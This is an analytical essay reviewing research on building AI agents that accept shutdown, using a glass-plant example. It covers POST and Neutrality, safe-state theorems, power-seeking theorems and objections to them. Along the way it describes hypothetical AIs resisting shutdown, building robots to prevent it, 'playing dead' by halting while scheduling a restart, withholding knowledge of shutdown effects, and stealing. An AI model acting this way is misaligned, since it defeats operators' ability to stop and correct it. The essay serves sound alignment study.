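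In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) looks for a condition simple enough to train into an AI without settling such cases. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the AI, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. *POST* stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". An AI that satisfies it has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

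Here a preference is a pattern of behaviour. The AI prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley gives the example of someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. An ordinary utility function can't describe this pattern, because pistachio would need the same score as two flavours with different scores.

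To train an AI this way, designers reduce its reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevent it from seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. *Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) found that, in new environments, agents trained this way were also significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut down.

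A deployed AI doesn't know how long it will run, so each of its actions could lead to several lengths. From POST and some conditions that he expects any competent agent to meet, Thornley derives *Neutrality*, which means that the AI never pays to make one length more likely than another. In his example, an AI that only wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip on resisting it:

| | Total if it shuts down after one step | Total if it shuts down after two steps | Expected total |
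|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An AI that maximised its expected total would resist shutdown. A neutral AI compares the actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, so the neutral AI allows it.

Sometimes one action is better for short trajectories and another for long ones. Suppose an AI can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 on the second step if it is still running. *Neutrality+* settles such cases by having the AI choose the action with the highest value of:

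Σ *u*<sub>l</sub>(*X*<sub>l</sub>)

where *X*<sub>l</sub> is what the action leads to if the trajectory has length *l*, and *u*<sub>l</sub> is the utility function for that length. Taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2, and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the AI invests. The formula leaves out the probability of each length, though designers can adjust the scales of the utility functions to make some lengths count for more. The AI acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down.

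### What happens after the last step

POST places almost no constraints on the off state. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so that a neutral robot will still take care not to get hit by a car. By that definition, the trajectory ends when the signal arrives, regardless of what is still running.

Suppose the glass plant's AI controls the cooling pump directly and could connect a backup controller in the time it takes to make one pane. Without the backup, it makes 100 panes if it shuts down after one shift and 200 if it shuts down after two. With the backup, it makes 99 or 199. If the AI's preferences are only about panes, Neutrality requires it to leave out the backup, however likely a shutdown is. When the shutdown signal comes, the AI will obey it and leave a hot reactor without cooling.

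The designers could subtract 1,000 from any trajectory that ends without a backup. The AI would then score −900 or −800 without the backup and 99 or 199 with it, so it would connect the backup. An ordinary maximiser with the same penalty might prevent the shutdown instead, but a neutral AI gains nothing from a change in timing alone. POST therefore has the advantage that designers can give the AI a reason to prepare for shutdown without also giving it a reason to avoid shutdown, though they still have to know that the pump matters.

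Subagents make shutdown harder to specify. Thornley points out that an exact copy of a neutral AI will also be neutral, and that the AI would have to do some retraining to produce a capable version that wasn't, which people could watch for. This is a good answer for successor models, but the plant's thermostat and scheduled jobs aren't copies of the AI.

A neutral AI may also build a robot in advance to resist shutdown on its behalf. In one of Thornley's examples, the AI is about to learn whether it has a chance to earn an extra $3. A robot could make early shutdown less likely if the AI does have that chance. Long trajectories would then include more of the profitable cases, raising their average earnings from $2.50 to about $3.33, while short trajectories would still earn $2. The AI builds the robot if doing so is free. If the robot costs $1, the averages fall to about $2.33 and $1, and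 the AI doesn't build it.

Thornley expects such arrangements to be costly in practice. He also expects a neutral AI to choose the cheapest version, which people would probably notice. But in his example, Neutrality+ favours building the robot at any cost below about 42 cents. The plant's AI already has 40 robots, so adapting one might be cheap.

### Safe states as an input

Other theorems leave the definition of "off" to the designers. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, model shutdown as a set of safe states that an AI can't leave once it has entered them. The designers can choose any such states, so they could require the AI to shut down within five minutes, or without having created remote subagents, though Gunter and colleagues admit that subagents may be hard to quantify.

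They ask whether an AI that shuts down in one setting will also do so in a similar one. The first result concerns AIs whose reward is close to the best possible. Suppose every policy within a margin *ε* of the best reaches a safe state in fewer than 10 steps on average in the original setting. In a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within *ε* ÷ 2 of the best will then do so in fewer than 11, provided it doesn't "play dead".

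An AI plays dead if it goes to a state that closely resembles a safe state but isn't one. For example, the plant's AI might halt at 11 p.m. after scheduling a job to restart it at midnight. This differs from a real shutdown by only one line in a file, so an arbitrarily small change in the setting can give an AI the opportunity to play dead. The theorem has to exclude such cases by assumption, and designers who want to use it have to find them.

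A second result, for systems such as language models, limits how quickly the probability of failing to shut down can rise as the inputs become less like those in testing. Neither result requires the AI to share its operators' aims, so both could be useful to engineers who already have a good list of safe states. But this definition of safety is looser than shutdown instructability, because it allows the AI to resist for a while, or to influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it eventually shuts down.

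Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) puts more of the requirements into the AI's goals. Nayebi gives the AI five separate utility functions in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and pursuing its task. No gain on the task can outweigh a loss on anything above it. This ordering addresses the case of an AI that saves effort by building machines without off buttons. To limit impact, Nayebi adapts attainable utility preservation, so someone still has to choose a baseline.

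### The case for needing intent alignment

All these proposals leave people to define part of the off state, which supports the argument that a harmless stop requires intent alignment. A halt is easy to define, but it may be harmful. Whether a stop is harmless depends on whether people mind the effects that remain afterwards. Designers can't list the effects people would mind in situations they haven't foreseen, so the AI has to judge them. An AI that judges them correctly and acts on its judgement is already trying to do what people want.

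Gwern similarly objected, in the discussion of Goldstein's draft, that definitions of shutdown tend to assume the hard questions are already solved, such as which copies and successors count as the AI. Defining "harmless" raises the same problem, with far more cases to decide.

The last step of the argument may be too strong. An AI could try to do what people want while shutting down and pursue other goals the rest of the time. POST might make this more feasible, because it removes one reason for the AI to treat shutdown as a threat to those other goals. But the AI would still have to learn what people mind about a shutdown, and Thornley designed POST to avoid complicated conditions of this kind.

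### A plant nobody understands

The possible ways around the argument all work reasonably well for the original glass plant, so a harder case is a better test of them.

Suppose the AI has spent three years rebuilding the plant. The coating now comes from 200 small reactors running a process the AI invented, and the AI adjusts their temperatures every few minutes. The engineers can measure what goes in and what comes out, but they can't explain why the temperatures have to change.

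The first way is to list safe states in advance, as engineers do for cranes and presses. The engineers could still require every vessel to be cool and the air to be free of toxic gas, but they no longer know how to reach that state, because the chemical that stopped the old reaction might make the new one explode. Their list could also miss a hazard that nobody has seen, such as a by-product that becomes toxic after six weeks in a cold tank. Gunter and colleagues' theorem wouldn't help, because the plant is no longer only slightly different from the one the engineers tested.

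Specifying a harmless stop also takes much less knowledge of human values than specifying a good future. People who disagree about almost everything else would agree that the plant shouldn't poison its neighbours. Carey and Everitt define caution by whether shutting down leaves people above or below a neutral level, which doesn't require ranking every possible future.

In the rebuilt plant, though, the engineers know what they value but can't predict what the reactors will do after a halt. Only the AI can, and an AI that isn't trying to help has no particular reason to tell them. People also agree less about what counts as harmless in the rest of the business. If cancelling an order would bankrupt a small supplier, the owner and the supplier may disagree about whether the stop is harmless.

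A crude halt might also work if made early enough. If the operators had switched off the AI three years ago, they would have had a plant they understood. To preserve that option, they could switch off the AI regularly as a drill and reject any change that made the drill dangerous.

Drills find common problems well but are poor at finding rare ones. Suppose a halt would be harmful at 1% of moments, and drills are held at random times. A year of monthly drills would have about an 89% chance of missing the problem (0.99<sup>12</sup>). A drill that found the problem would do so by causing the harm, and the operators would need about 300 drills for a 95% chance of finding it.

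Finally, the operators could ask the AI what stopping would involve and then tell it which steps to take. This requires an AI that follows instructions, but not necessarily one that works out for itself what they want. If they asked every morning, they would have a recent answer in an emergency. The other approaches are limited by how well the engineers understand the plant, while this one uses the AI's better understanding.

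A complete answer might contain 100,000 effects, however, and "list the important ones" requires the AI to judge which effects people would mind. An AI that answers as the operators intended is intent-aligned, at least when answering questions. That may be easier to achieve than intent alignment in everything it does, and the operators can check some of the answers by asking a second AI, or by stopping one of the 200 reactors and comparing the result with the prediction. This approach seems the most promising of the four for the rebuilt plant, but it still requires some intent alignment, which concedes part of the argument it was meant to answer.

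### Short goals and long stops

A harmless stop is hard to describe, which is also the best support for the claim that a safe shutdown is no easier to obtain than a takeover. A goal such as "fill space with copies of this machine" is short, but describing a harmless stop for even a single plant requires mentioning pumps, trucks and gas orders.

The designers need a rule that gives the right answer at any moment, and this is a bigger problem than the length of the description. The original plant has 354 items, counting each machine, vehicle and order separately. If an abort has to tell each item to stop now, stop later or carry on, recording all the choices takes about 561 bits, or 70 bytes, which is roughly one line of text. Somebody who knew the right answer for this moment could write it down easily, but they would need a different answer an hour later, when the trucks had moved and a new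 batch had started.

The goal of filling space with copies also tolerates much more error than the goal of stopping harmlessly, because far more outcomes count as a takeover than as a harmless stop. An AI that slightly misunderstands "copies" will still fill space with something, but one that slightly misunderstands "harmless" may keep the pump running and yet cancel the electricity contract.

This makes the claim plausible for an abort that designers have to specify for every situation. The claim doesn't apply to a halt, or to an abort in a plant that engineers understand well enough to describe. A takeover also requires more than a goal, since an AI told to fill space with copies must still be able to do it, while nearly any computer can halt.

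### Is resistance likely, and what does preventing it cost?

Thorstad questions how much of this work is necessary. He focuses on AIs whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and asks whether they would refuse a request to stop. The usual argument for thinking they would is that staying on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an AI may have many goals. If it cares about human welfare as well as making steel, staying on could help it make steel while the catastrophe destroyed human welfare. The argument therefore needs a further premise about how much weight the AI gives to each goal.

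He also distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers after a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep working, but prefer to stop once somebody asked it to. The request would be evidence that something was wrong, so an AI that cared about the outcome would have a new reason to shut down.

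A theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) supports the opposite conclusion. It concerns an AI in a new situation from which it can't reach any state it encountered in training. Suppose the AI has learned a one-time reward of 200 for shutting down and a reward of 1 for each visit to another state, which it can keep revisiting. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, the repeated visits are worth about 100, so the AI shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 and the visits are worth about 20,000, so it stays on. Any reward function that favours shutdown can be turned into one that doesn't by a swap like this, and there are more such swaps when there are more states to revisit. If training is equally likely to produce any of these reward functions, the AI will probably avoid shutdown.

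Thorstad denies that they are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never come across one. This is a strong objection to using the theorem to predict what current models will do, because they do generalize from one situation to another. It doesn't show that they will generalize correctly about shutdown.

If Thorstad is right, designers can worry less about resistance, but they still have to specify a harmless stop. The dog only has to open its mouth to obey, but a well-meaning AI that immediately stopped all its equipment would leave the plant's trucks stopped in traffic. Thorstad's optimism also depends on the AI caring somewhat about what people want, which is already partial intent alignment.

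He also complains that some solutions impose a *safety tax*, meaning they make the AI less useful. He discusses simple games in which agents collect coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. An agent trained to satisfy POST chooses at random between a short game and a long one. If the short game were worth 1 coin and the long one 10, the POST agent would average 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would get 10. The loss would grow without limit as the long game became more valuable.

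Thornley accepts a similar drawback for neutral agents in the wider world. In one example, an AI can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will make another $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance that people shut it down before then is 99% if it steals and 1% if it works honestly. The user can expect about $100 from honest work and $3 from theft. A neutral AI steals, because theft earns a dollar more whether or not the shutdown comes early.

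Thornley answers that people can shut the AI down, train it to avoid theft and try again as often as necessary. This is reasonable for an AI that manages a bank account, if the owner can return the money. At the glass plant, the operators would have to find another way to keep the reactor cool before they first shut the AI down.
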